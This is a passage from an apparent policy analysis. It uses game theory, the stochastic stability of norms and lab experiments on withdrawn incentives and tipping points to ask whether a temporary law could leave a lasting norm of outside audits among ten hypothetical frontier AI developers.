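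When the whole budget is spent on compliance, rewards produce more coordination than punishments at every budget tested. The advantage is clearest with small budgets, and rewards also do better in highly competitive markets. The results are more mixed when part of the budget pays firms to sign. If one technology is much more profitable than the other, punishments lead by up to 7.5 percentage points and rewards by at most about 1.5. If the profits are closer, rewards lead by up to 31 points and punishments by up to 11. In the game with the large profit difference, coordination under rewards falls almost to zero when most of the budget goes to signing, which leaves little to reward compliance.

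This model resembles a voluntary pledge more than a law. A firm can avoid punishment by not signing, so the threat of punishment may discourage it from joining. A law that covers every developer doesn't have this problem. The model also differs from the audit example, where developers gain by doing the same thing, because its firms gain by choosing different technologies.

Fines are riskier than rewards when officials don't know whether a practice is worth requiring. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) return to their model of an AI race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, this time letting safe developers influence their rivals. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe one, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.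 Slowing unsafe rivals promotes safety under a wider range of conditions than speeding up safe ones. But if the risk of a setback is low enough that everyone would be better off taking it, slowing unsafe rivals can make developers too cautious, while rewarding safe ones doesn't. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards safer when the level of risk is unknown.

Government fines and subsidies might work differently from these incentives between rivals. They can also weaken developers' own moral motives, an effect called crowding out.

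### How long the pressure must last

Even developers that want to comply may need time, because auditors are scarce and records need work. Suppose that in each quarter of the year, a quarter of the developers still without an audit get one. The average number with audits after *n* quarters is

10 × (1 − 0.75^*n*).

The average number of audited developers reaches seven after just over four quarters and nine after eight. A one-year law would end with an average of 6.8, slightly too few to keep the practice going. After a two-year law, two of the nine could drop out and the other seven would still gain from their audits.

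The right length depends heavily on the speed of adoption:

| Share of the remaining developers that switch each quarter | Time until seven have audits | Time until nine have audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 25% | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 0.4 years | 0.8 years |

Legislators would have to guess this speed when choosing an expiry date. If there were too few auditors, an otherwise sensible two-year law could end far too early.

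Starting a practice may also not be enough if its benefits take time to appear. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that a smoke-free bar's new customers don't become regulars immediately, and that people take about two years to adapt to some changes. If a law ends before then, businesses have paid to switch for nothing. But if two years would have been enough, a ten-year smoking ban keeps smokers out of every bar for eight years longer than necessary.

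### Why developers might wait for the law to end

A developer that expects audits to end when the law expires will spend as little on them as possible. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that under a temporary smoking ban, bar owners might put up cheap signs, keep their old furniture, and avoid hiring staff who would leave if smoking returned.

Suppose a developer can hire an outside team for 6 a year, or spend 8 on its own records and tools and then only 2 a year on audits. Both options cost 12 over two years, so a developer hires the team if it expects to need audits for less time than that, and invests if it expects to need them for longer. When the law ends, a developer that hired the team still needs six audited competitors to make its next audit worthwhile, while one that invested needs only two. So expecting audits to continue leads developers to invest in ways that make them more likely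 to continue.

Shortly before the law expires, a developer may prefer paying the fine to complying. Suppose it can't hire a team, the fine is 7 a year and the law has six months left. Setting up and running audits would cost it 9, and even with nine audited competitors it would get back only 5 before the law ended. Its net cost would be at least 4, compared with 3.5 for the fine, so it would pay the fine if it expected the practice to collapse afterwards.

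Subsidizing set-up costs would reduce this problem, as would spending on things that outlast the law, such as trained auditors and shared testing tools. These make audits cheaper for all developers, including those that waited. If the yearly cost of an audit fell from 6 to 4, the adoption threshold would fall from 60 to 40 percent, and five developers rather than seven could keep the practice going.

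Van der Ploeg and Venables cite evidence that the unit cost of wind turbines, solar panels and batteries falls by 20 to 40 percent each time their total use doubles. Audits depend more on skilled labour, so they may get cheaper more slowly. Van der Ploeg and Venables also describe work by the economist Bård Harstad, who finds that governments that cannot bind their successors should give larger subsidies to technologies that make later investment more valuable or take longer to mature. Training auditors fits this description better than paying for one year's audits.

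### When a temporary law is worth trying

Ginsburg and colleagues propose a test for whether to pass a temporary law. It is justified if and only if

*p*B > SC1 + *p*SC2 + (1 − *p*)SC0.

- *p* is the probability that a better equilibrium exists.
- B is the gain from that equilibrium compared with the present one.
- SC1 is the cost of switching from present behaviour to what the law requires.
- SC2 is the cost of switching from what the law requires to the better equilibrium.
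- SC0 is the cost of switching back to the old behaviour if no better equilibrium exists.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 for the ten developers. The better equilibrium is worth 4 a year to each of them, so B is 40 if we count only the first year after the law ends. Suppose also that each developer loses 1.5 to disruption when it starts audits and 0.5 when it stops them, so SC1 is 15 and SC0 is 5. SC2 is 0 because the law already requires what the developers would do in the better equilibrium. The left side is 20 and the right side is 15 + 0 + 2.5 = 17.5, so the law meets the condition. It would fail if *p* were below about 0.44.

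The answer depends mostly on how long the gain lasts. If audits continued for five years after the law ended, B would be 200 and a *p* of about 10 percent would be enough.

The formula also ignores gains and losses while the law is in force, although Ginsburg and colleagues discuss the losses separately. A two-year law brings the developers 80 units before it ends if the audits are as useful as hoped, but wastes 120 if they turn out to be useless. At even odds, the expected loss is 20 units, more than the 2.5 by which the law passed the formula's test. The law would then be worth trying only if its benefits were likely to last more than a year.

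Nobody will know *p* or B precisely beforehand, since one purpose of the law is to find them out. Ginsburg and colleagues advise trying a temporary law only where there is some reason to think both are fairly large and the switching costs are fairly small.

### How to end the measure

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date or when a set condition is met. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that a law could expire after eighteen months of measurably high compliance. This works only if compliance is easy to measure, as it is for indoor smoking bans, where devices can detect traces of smoke in the air. Published audits are easy to count, but their quality is harder to judge.

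For the ten developers, the law might end once nine have had audits for four quarters in a row. If 25% of the developers without audits start them each quarter, this takes about three years. A developer can wait for a fixed date to arrive, but under this rule refusing to comply may only make the law last longer. Any two developers could also keep the law in force by refusing audits, which a large company might want if the law hurts its smaller rivals more. A final date, perhaps five years after the law starts, would limit how long they could extend it.

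High compliance under a fine doesn't prove that developers would comply without one. Lowering the fine in stages gives better evidence. In the original example, every developer keeps its audit whatever the fine. If everyone shares the benefit instead, all developers drop their audits once the fine falls below 5. A cut from 7 to 4 would distinguish the two cases while the law was still in force, so the regulator could restore the fine without new legislation.

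Another option is to withdraw the law in some places first. Ginsburg and colleagues caution that a result in one place makes the same result elsewhere more plausible but not certain. Such a trial would also be difficult with frontier AI, because a few companies sell to many jurisdictions. If California dropped an audit rule that New York kept, a company might continue its audits only because New York still required them.

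The government could release some developers from the rule instead. If it released three of the ten and all three stopped their audits, the other seven would still gain from their own. But the three might get an unfair advantage, so the trial would have to be short.

The law could also return automatically if compliance fell. Audits stop being worthwhile when fewer than seven developers have them, and the rest may then quickly drop out, so the law should return before that point. Restoring the fine when fewer than eight had audits would leave a small margin. But developers might then keep their audits only because they feared the fine, in which case the practice would not be self-sustaining. If the benefit of audits is shared, two developers could also stop without triggering the fine and leave the other eight to pay for audits. The automatic return should therefore expire on a set date,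 after which the developers' behaviour would show whether they still need the threat.

### Bad drafting, weak enforcement and repeated renewal

Legislators may take less care over a law that will soon expire. Ginsburg and colleagues accept this and conclude that temporary laws work best when the rule is simple, like a smoking ban. A rule requiring AI developers to publish an outside audit every year is less simple, because someone has to define what the audit must examine and who counts as an outsider. A weak definition could make superficial audits the lasting norm.

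Heijmans gives examples of early policies that locked in the wrong technology. Light-water reactors dominate nuclear power today because US Navy Captain Hyman Rickover preferred them, although evidence now suggests two rival designs were better. Heijmans recommends moderate subsidies when the government doesn't know which outcome is best, because aggressive ones can push people into a bad choice. This supports subsidizing part of the cost of audits and letting developers try different methods before the law requires a particular one.

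Enforcement may also weaken as the end approaches. Officials have less reason to start a case under a law that is about to expire, and developers know this. A fine of 7 deters a developer that expects to be alone only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above 86 percent. With a fine of 12, a chance above 50 percent is enough. The law could also allow penalties after it expires for violations committed while it was in force. If enforcement still stopped six months early, a two-year law would in effect last six quarters, long enough for an average of 8.2 developers to adopt audits in the example.

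Repeated renewal is harder to prevent. A temporary law is appealing partly because both sides can accept it, since supporters expect the new behaviour to last and opponents expect the old behaviour to return. Opponents lose their reason to compromise if they expect the legislature to keep extending the law. Ginsburg and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't justify continual renewal, since renewing the law undermines the claim that it only needed to change the starting point. They add that the same argument supports repealing some permanent laws, including smoking bans. Their reply shows that supporters would be inconsistent if they kept renewing the law, but it doesn't prevent them from renewing it.

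The legislature could require a gap of a year before anyone can renew the law, so that legislators debating renewal would have to consider what developers did without it. A later legislature could repeal this requirement. Developers also have less reason to wait for the law to end if they expect it to continue, and a required gap would remove that expectation. If everyone shares the benefit of audits, the audits would stop during the gap, and the ten developers would lose 40 units.

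## Would the norm survive mistakes, shocks and new entrants?

After a two-year law has led all ten developers to commission audits, the norm is an equilibrium, which guarantees only that no developer gains by stopping alone. If several stopped in the same year, perhaps because their auditors resigned or their managers misjudged what competitors would do, the others might lose money by continuing. How long the norm lasts therefore depends on how many developers can stop at once before the rest are better off stopping too.

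Game theorists use stochastic stability to study whether a norm would survive such disturbances. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, defined it because the standard concept of a stable strategy in biology doesn't describe how a system behaves in the long run when random events keep disturbing it. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful choices spread but mistakes can happen in any period. The mistakes drastically reduced the number of equilibria that could prevail in the long run.

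### Counting the mistakes

Suppose each of ten developers looks at how many of the others have audits and makes the choice that would be best for it if the others didn't change theirs. Without mistakes, if all ten start with audits or all ten start without them, they stay that way forever.

Suppose each developer also has a small chance every year of making the wrong choice, independently of the others. Neither pattern can then last forever, because enough mistakes will eventually coincide to end it. In the long run, the share of years the industry spends in each pattern doesn't depend on where it started, and the pattern that is harder to leave gets the larger share.

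It takes four mistakes to end the audits. If four developers drop out, each of the remaining six has only five audited competitors and loses 0.44 by continuing. Starting the audits from nothing takes six mistakes, because an audit pays only for a developer with six audited competitors. (With exactly six audited developers, those six want to stop and the other four want to start, so the result depends on who reconsiders first.)

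If each developer errs 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least four mistakes in a year, enough to end the audits, is about 1.3 percent, so the audits would last 78 years on average. Bringing them back after a collapse would take at least six mistakes in a year. The chance of that is about 0.015 percent, so it would take about 6,800 years.

| Chance of a mistake per developer per year | Average years until audits collapse | Average years until they return | Share of the long run with audits |
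|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 157 | 5% |
| 10% | 78 | 6,800 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 970 | 363,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 4.9 billion | 0.01% |

These figures assume that the industry switches whenever exactly six developers have audits. If a randomly chosen developer reconsiders first, the yearly chances at a 10 percent error rate fall to 0.8 and 0.006 percent, but the ranking stays the same.

The table also shows why the number of mistakes matters more as mistakes become rarer. With an error rate of ε, the chance of exactly four mistakes is close to 210ε⁴ and the chance of exactly six is close to 210ε⁶. The first is about 1/ε² times the second, and this ratio grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The industry then spends almost all its time without audits, so having no audits is the stochastically stable pattern, even though every developer would earn more with audits.

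### The link to risk dominance

The test for risk dominance is a simpler way to get the same answer. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, by Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), states it for games with two players and two options. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player would lose more by leaving while the other player stays.

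A developer loses 4 by dropping its audit when all the others have one, and 6 by ordering an audit when nobody else has one. Going without audits is therefore risk-dominant, meaning that a developer that expects half of the others to have audits does better without one.

In large populations where everyone is equally likely to err in every situation, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the stochastically stable one. Universal auditing is that equilibrium if the adoption threshold is below one half, which means a cost below 5. With only ten developers, the number of mistakes needed to switch equilibria is rounded to a whole number, so costs between about 4.4 and 5.6 produce a tie in which five mistakes are enough to start or end auditing.

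### What a permanently lower cost adds

Suppose the two-year law also leads to enough auditors being trained to permanently cut the yearly cost of an audit from 6 to 4. An audit is then worth its cost to a developer with as few as four audited competitors. It now takes six mistakes to end the audits and four to start them, instead of four and six.

| Yearly cost of an audit | Mistakes that can end the audits | Mistakes that can start them | Average years until collapse at a 10% error rate |
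|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 610 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 78 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |

All ten developers have audits when the law ends, whether the cost is 4 or 6. But if the law changes only their expectations, the norm it leaves is easier to destroy than to rebuild. If the law also permanently lowers the cost, the norm lasts far longer, and mistakes alone would restore it after a collapse in 78 years on average. With a 20 percent error rate, which may be more realistic for a new practice, the norm would last 157 years at the lower cost and 8 at the higher one.

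The years are useful for comparison but not as literal forecasts, since AI companies and their products will change beyond recognition long before then. The comparison matters because the cost affects whether the norm survives a bad year. At a cost of 4, the norm survives if half of the developers lapse at once, but at a cost of 6 it survives no more than three lapses.

### Large industries and close rivals

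Waiting times grow very quickly with the number of developers. With 100 developers and a cost of 6, the audits would end only after 40 simultaneous mistakes. At a 10 percent error rate, that would happen about once in 340 trillion years. The stochastically stable outcome then doesn't matter in practice, because the industry would stay in whichever state the law left it.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines what people do in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. This supports the case for temporary laws, which depend on the starting point having lasting effects. But he also found that if people interact with only a few neighbours, the balance of mistakes may decide the outcome soon enough to matter.

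For example, suppose the ten developers form a circle and each compares itself only with its two closest rivals, one on each side. An audit is worth 10 to a developer if both rivals have one and 5 if only one does. If an audit costs 6, a single lapse can end the norm. Both neighbours of the developer that lapsed now lose 1 by continuing, and if either drops out before that developer returns, the others will stop their audits one after another around the circle.

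When an audit costs 4, it is worthwhile for a developer if at least one rival is audited. A single developer that tries an audit can therefore lead all the others to adopt the norm, but at least five must stop auditing for the norm to end. The norm spreads and collapses faster when developers are close rivals, so the cost of auditing matters even sooner in such an industry.

Frontier AI is a small industry and some of its companies watch particular rivals closely, so it is more like the circle than the population of 100. A safety norm in the industry could collapse within a few years of a law expiring.

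### Where the mistakes come from

The prediction depends on the assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that without some restriction of this kind, rare mistakes don't rule out any equilibrium that could last forever if nobody made mistakes. For each such equilibrium, there are error rates, all as small as desired, at which the population will spend almost all its time there.

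Their worked example happens to match the audits at a cost of 6. Two players each get 8 if both choose the first option and 6 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first gets 0 and the other gets 4. A player who switches alone therefore loses 4 when leaving the better equilibrium and 6 when leaving the worse one. The adoption threshold for the first option is 60 percent, and the worse equilibrium prevails when error rates are equal.

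Bergin and Lipman then make mistakes rarer near the better equilibrium by giving them a probability of ε^α instead of ε. In a large population, the better equilibrium prevails if α is above 1.5. They think a difference in mistake rates is plausible if mistakes represent experiments, because people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to try something else.

A modest difference in error rates would be enough to favor audits among the ten developers. If they err 10 percent of the time when nobody has audits and 3 percent of the time when everybody does, each pattern lasts about 6,800 years, and neither prevails. If the error rate when everybody has audits is 2 percent instead, the industry would have audits about 83 percent of the time in the long run.

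Bergin and Lipman accept that a fixed ratio between error rates makes no difference in the limit. If one rate is always three times the other as both approach zero, counting mistakes still gives the right answer. This defense of the original theory is of little help with real companies, because their mistakes aren't vanishingly rare.

Error rates could also differ in the opposite direction. Companies probably take more care when more is at stake, so mistakes that lose them more should be rarer. In the logit rule, a standard model of this, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff lost. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, use this rule to find the most likely sequence of mistakes by which a population leaves an established convention. A sequence is less likely the larger its total loss, and under fairly general conditions the most likely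 one repeats the same mistake.

At a cost of 6, ending the audits requires four developers to accept losses of 4, 2.9, 1.8 and 0.7 units in turn, a total of 9.3. Starting them from nothing requires six developers to accept losses totaling 19.3, the same sum that a government would pay to sign them up one at a time. The state without audits is therefore again much harder to leave than the state with them. At a cost of 4 the totals are reversed, with losses of 19.3 needed to end the audits and 9.3 to start them. The advantage of a permanently lower cost therefore doesn't depend on treating all mistakes as equally likely.

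The norm could still fail under other patterns of error. Bergin and Lipman's theorem allows for developers so careless about audits that even an undemanding norm wouldn't last. Predicting whether a real norm will last therefore requires knowing why companies lapse, for example from records of missed or late safety reports.

### Deliberate deviation and forward-looking companies

Large companies also depart from a practice on purpose. Hwang and Rey-Bellet consider people who experiment only with conventions they would benefit from if everyone adopted them. When they apply this to bargaining, such experiments lead to a more equal division than undirected mistakes do, because only the side that would benefit pushes for a change.

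Each of the ten developers prefers the pattern with audits. If they experimented only to reach the pattern they prefer, they would sometimes try audits when nobody had them, but nobody would deliberately abandon an established norm. The norm could then end only through accidents or outside shocks.

Real developers may have different interests. A famous company that customers trust without an audit might want the norm to end because audits help its smaller rivals. If it refuses its audit every year, three lapses among the other nine are enough to end the norm. At a 10 percent error rate, the audits would last 19 years on average instead of 78.

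The theory also assumes that developers respond only to the present pattern. After four lapses, a developer that keeps its audit loses 0.44 that year, but it would earn 4 the next year if everyone returned. Keeping the audit is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a full recovery by more than about 11 percentage points. Companies that look ahead and talk to one another could keep the norm through a bad year that would end it in the model. They could also agree to restart the audits together instead of waiting thousands of years for six mistakes to restart them.

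Looking ahead can also speed up a collapse. A developer that expects three others to abandon the norm next year has little reason to sign a long contract with an auditor. Which effect is stronger depends on whether companies see a lapse as an accident or as a decision to quit, so a public explanation from the company that lapsed could help keep the others following the norm.

Companies are also unlikely to make their mistakes independently. Suppose four of the ten use the same audit firm, which has a 5 percent chance of failing each year. One failure would have the same effect as four separate mistakes, and it would happen once in 20 years on average even if the developers never made a mistake. A subsidy that trains auditors at several firms would reduce this risk as well as the cost.

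### New competitors

A new developer strengthens the norm if it decides whether to be audited by what it would gain. With ten competitors already audited, it would gain 4 from an audit of its own, so it gets one. The danger comes from newcomers that refuse audits whatever the others do, perhaps because their customers don't ask for them.

Each newcomer that refuses audits lowers the share of the other developers' competitors that are audited, and so reduces the benefit of their own audits. With two such newcomers, an audited developer has nine audited competitors out of eleven, and its benefit falls from 10 to 8.2. If an audit costs 6, the norm survives five such newcomers. With six, the original ten developers exactly break even, and with seven, the audits end even if no one makes a mistake.

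| Newcomers that refuse audits | Lapses among the original ten that can end the audits, at a cost of 6 | At a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | None needed | 3 |

The norm becomes fragile well before it disappears. With five newcomers and a cost of 6, the original developers still gain 0.4 each from their audits, but a single lapse would make the norm collapse. An observer who looked only at their behaviour might not notice this fragility. At a cost of 4, the norm would survive thirteen newcomers.

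The table gives all developers equal weight. If customers compare a company mainly with the market leaders, a small newcomer without an audit does little harm to the norm, but a single refusal by a large developer could do more harm than the table indicates.

### Rising costs

Competition can also increase what a developer loses by following the practice. If an audit delays a release by a month, the developer loses more when a rival is likely to release something better during that month. For each extra unit of loss, the norm can survive one fewer mistake. At a loss of 9, a single mistake is enough to end it.

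Above 10, the equilibrium with audits disappears, because a developer would pay more for an audit than it gained even if all nine competitors had audits. The developers face a prisoner's dilemma if everyone would still be better off with audits, for example because audits also prevent accidents that would harm the whole industry.

Newcomers and rising costs can reinforce each other. Suppose each newcomer without an audit also raises the cost of an audit by 0.5. With three newcomers, the benefit of an audit falls to 7.5 and its cost rises to 7.5, so the original developers only break even. A fourth newcomer ends the norm, whereas it would have taken seven if the cost had not risen.

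Even a temporary rise in the cost of audits can have a lasting effect. If a shortage of auditors pushes the cost to 11 for a year, all ten developers stop getting audited. When the cost returns to 6, none of them resumes, because each sees nine unaudited competitors. Another temporary measure might be needed to restart the audits. Postponing that year's audits by agreement could be safer than letting each developer decide, provided everyone believes that the audits will resume.

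### Attitudes to risk

So far, the developers have cared only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang ask what happens if they also care about risk. In their model, an uncertain payoff *R* is worth

(1/β) log E[e^(β*R*)],

where E is the average over the possible results. A positive β gives more weight to good results and describes a risk-seeking player, while a negative β describes a risk-averse one.

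Suppose an audit is worth 4 to a developer if a randomly chosen competitor also has one, and −6 if not. At even odds, the average payoff is −1. By the formula, a developer with a β of 0.1 values this gamble at +0.2, and one with a β of −0.1 values it at −2.2. The adoption threshold falls from 60 to 48 percent for the first developer and rises to 71 percent for the second.

This small appetite for risk is enough for the audits to prevail in a large population. Mohammadi and colleagues prove more generally that when one equilibrium has a higher payoff and the other protects players against the worst case, sufficiently risk-seeking players end up in the first and sufficiently risk-averse players in the second. The result holds both when all mistakes are equally likely and under the logit rule. A company that is cautious about its profits may therefore be harder to recruit to a safety norm than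 a bold one, because the cautious company worries more about being audited alone.

An equilibrium that has both advantages prevails whatever the players' attitude to risk. The audits would have both if being the only developer without an audit were at least as bad as being the only one with an audit. If an audit cost 6, customers or insurers would have to penalise an unaudited developer by at least 6 when its competitors had audits. A norm with that much outside support wouldn't depend on the companies' attitude to risk.

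Companies may also differ in their attitudes to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, by Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), shows that the long-run result can be a split in which one group follows the better practice and the other doesn't. In one example, 30 of 100 players are risk-seeking and 70 are risk-averse. It takes 3 mistakes to move from the worse practice to the split and 28 to move back. Moving from the split to the better practice takes another 58. The average payoff is 1.97 in the split, compared with 2 if everyone follows the worse practice and 4 if everyone follows the better one.

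In the paper's model, with the same payoffs and 100 players who start out neutral about risk, a planner must make 34 of them more risk-seeking to bring everyone to the better practice. Changing only about 4 to 33 percent of the population produces a split that is worse than doing nothing. Making players extremely risk-seeking can't compensate for reaching too few of them, and reaching everyone doesn't help if each player changes too little. If the planner leaves existing players unchanged, it must add 51 new risk-seeking players instead.

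Governments can't easily change how companies feel about risk, and the proposal is mainly meant for artificial agents that people can train. But attitudes affect the result only by changing adoption thresholds, and lowering the cost of audits changes those too. The same method of counting mistakes can therefore show how many of the ten developers need cheaper audits.

A programme could permanently cut the cost to 1 for some developers, for example by building tools that fit their systems, and leave it at 6 for the others. If it reaches three of the ten, audits for all ten become the stochastically stable outcome, whereas if it reaches only two, no pattern clearly prevails. With three reached, four lapses can still break up the full norm, but the three developers with lower-cost audits would probably keep theirs. Three more audits are then enough to bring back the rest, and at a 10 percent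 error rate this recovery takes roughly 40 years instead of 6,800.

If audits cost the other developers 8, the programme has to reach seven developers. If it reaches only five, the stochastically stable outcome is that half of the developers have audits, so a programme that runs out of money partway could leave the industry with a lasting split.

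## What happens in experiments when the incentive is removed?

In the models, a two-year law can leave a lasting norm because each developer expects the other nine to keep their audits. Economists have looked for the same effect in the laboratory by paying small groups extra to cooperate in a coordination problem, then stopping the extra pay. Some groups keep cooperating and others stop. Groups in a kind of prisoner's dilemma also keep cooperating for a time, although in theory they should stop at once.

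### A temporary bonus

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, had students in Barcelona and Cleveland play the employees of a firm whose output depends on whoever works least. Each firm had four employees, who stayed together for 30 rounds. In every round each employee chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort in the firm),

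where *B* is a bonus rate that the experimenters controlled.

At a bonus rate of 6, each employee earns 240 if all four choose an effort of 40, and 200 if all four choose 0. Any effort level that all four share is an equilibrium. But an employee who moves from 0 to 10 loses 50 if anyone stays at 0, and gains only 10 if everyone moves. The adoption threshold is therefore 100 percent, compared with 60 percent for the ten developers' audits.

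The rate was 6 for the first ten rounds, which trapped most firms, as Brandts and Cooper intended. In round ten, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms. For the next ten rounds, the rate rose for 48 firms and stayed at 6 for the other ten. The table shows how likely each colleague must be to move up from 0 to make it worthwhile for an employee to do the same, and the average effort after firms had time to adjust.

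| Bonus rate in rounds 11–20 | Chance needed for each colleague | Average effort in rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 8.4 |
| 8 | 85% | 32.6 |
| 10 | 79% | 34.7 |
| 14 | 71% | 25.7 |

(Brandts and Cooper give 76 percent for a rate of 14, but their payoffs imply 71.)

A small rise in the bonus worked at least as well as a large one. Brandts and Cooper can't firmly explain the weak result when the bonus was 14, but they think the bonus mattered mostly as a public signal for all four employees to raise their effort at the same time. A fresh start without extra money was not enough, because in firms where the bonus stayed at 6, average effort rose from 9 to 16 at the start of the second block but fell back within five rounds.

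This favours the cheaper subsidies for audits. An equal subsidy of 1 per developer works only if each expects about half of the others to join. The experiment suggests that offering a subsidy publicly and to everyone at once can create that expectation, but it doesn't always. In 11 of the 48 firms with a higher bonus, the lowest effort was still 0 in round 20.

In the last ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus for 19 of the firms that had been getting 14. Nine went down to 10, and their average lowest effort rose. The other ten went back to 6, and their average lowest effort fell sharply but stayed significantly above its level before the bonus.

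The ten firms behind that average behaved very differently. Two had never escaped from 0, and two stayed at the maximum of 40 throughout. In each of the other six, at least one employee reduced effort as soon as the bonus fell. Two of these six recovered because the remaining employees kept working hard until the others raised their effort again. In the other four, colleagues responded by cutting their own effort, and the firm settled at a lower level.

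Four of the eight firms that had something to lose kept it. With so few firms, the true rate could plausibly be from about 16 to 84 percent. In the abstract of the version published in 2006, Brandts and Cooper write that reductions in incentives "have little effect on behavior". That describes the cut to 10 well but understates the effect of the full withdrawal.

The six firms with a lapse are also a small test of whether a norm can survive mistakes. If everyone responds only to the present situation, one lapse ends cooperation when the threshold is 100 percent. Cooperation ended in four of the firms but survived in the other two because some employees accepted losses in the hope of a recovery, as forward-looking companies might.

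### Why a similar experiment found less

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, used the same kind of game and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They introduced temporary rewards or penalties, each of a fixed size, after groups had settled on low effort. These incentives ranged from nominal to substantial, and some applied only to the best outcome while others covered a wider range. All of them improved coordination while they lasted, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome after the incentives ended.

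*Path dependence in public-good games* (Bruttel and Friehe, 2011) compares the two designs. Both used fixed groups, five effort levels and 30 rounds. Brandts and Cooper's bonus depended on the lowest effort in the group, so the group earned a larger bonus each time that minimum rose. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, a group got the whole reward if its effort was high enough and none of it otherwise.

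Hamman and colleagues also had a control group that never received an incentive, whereas Brandts and Cooper compared the last ten rounds with the first ten. Time alone still seems unlikely to explain Brandts and Cooper's result, since the firms that stayed at a rate of 6 through round 20 showed no improvement in their lowest effort.

The form of the reward might explain the different results. A group that raises its effort to win a fixed prize may see no reason to keep it up once the prize is gone. When a proportional bonus ends, the reward for working together shrinks but doesn't vanish. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in several ways.

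Another possibility is that some groups had not stabilised when the incentive ended. In *Stand by Me*, Brandts, Cooper and colleagues (2016) gave each group one able employee who could make work easier for three less able ones, but who became somewhat less productive by helping. When the able employees could change their level of help every round, groups did slightly worse than groups without help. When the able employees had to commit to a level for an extended period, groups did significantly better. After a group had stabilised at high effort, reducing the help made little difference.

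Brandts and colleagues attribute the failures to overoptimism. In their model of the data, able employees believe too soon that they have taught the others to cooperate, and they stop helping before the new pattern is secure. They found something similar in an earlier experiment in which participants played managers and set the bonus themselves. Managers who changed the bonus less often than the median earned about 50 percent more than the rest.

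A government could make the same mistake with audits by repealing the law as soon as nine developers comply. The rule of waiting for four consecutive quarters of high compliance guards against this. Lowering the fine in stages also has some support, since effort held up after the cut from 14 to 10 but not, on average, after the cut from 14 to 6.

The experiments disagree less than their abstracts suggest. In Brandts and Cooper's experiment, half of the firms that had improved lost ground after the incentive was fully withdrawn. Hamman and colleagues report that groups tended to return to their earlier behavior, but not that all of them did. Neither result justifies assuming that a norm will outlast the incentive just because it could.

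### Replacing an established convention

Other experimenters have asked how many people must change before everyone else follows. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

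The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 percent of members, and an average of only 6 percent of the other participants had switched by the last round. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the others switched. In one case, the difference between failure and success was a single confederate.

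A quarter of the group is enough, even though a name is worth using only if at least half of one's partners use it, because people judge from a limited number of recent encounters. Centola and colleagues model them as remembering about twelve. If 25 percent of the group are confederates, the chance that at least seven of someone's last twelve partners were confederates is 1.4 percent. At 15 percent, the chance is 0.07 percent. Each person who switches after meeting that many confederates makes the next switch more likely.

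The experiment's 25 percent threshold, which would be three of ten developers, doesn't carry over to audits. The two names in the experiment were equally good, so the threshold for switching was one half, and nobody had to pay to switch. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal value. Their confederates also never gave up, whereas developers that a government pays to have audits may stop when the money does. If three such developers continued alone, each would lose 3.8 a year.

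In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) put 1,020 participants into 54 small societies, usually of 20 people, who repeatedly met in pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, so blue became the norm. Over time, a growing number of participants came to earn more from green. But when two people in a pair chose different colours, each paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the society had chosen the colour they had not chosen.

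If *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty, abandoning blue is worthwhile once a share of

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

of the others have abandoned it. Some people will move earlier because they expect their example to speed up the change. With plausible assumptions about how many such people there are, Andreoni and colleagues predicted that a society would switch if this threshold was below about 35 percent and stay with blue if it was above. The experiment included thresholds of 23, 30 and 43 percent. The model correctly predicted what happened in 96 percent of the societies.

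The people who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. This fits the earlier calculation that a cautious company is harder to recruit to a safety norm than a bold one. When participants set the penalties themselves, they set them too high, and the blue norm survived after it had become harmful to everyone. A group can therefore hold back a change to its own norm that would benefit it.

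If the 35 percent limit applied to the ten developers, audits would spread without a law only if they cost less than 3.5. At a cost of 6, or even 4, the developers would wait. The comparison is rough, because a mismatch in the experiment hurts both people, while a developer without an audit loses nothing when it meets one with an audit.

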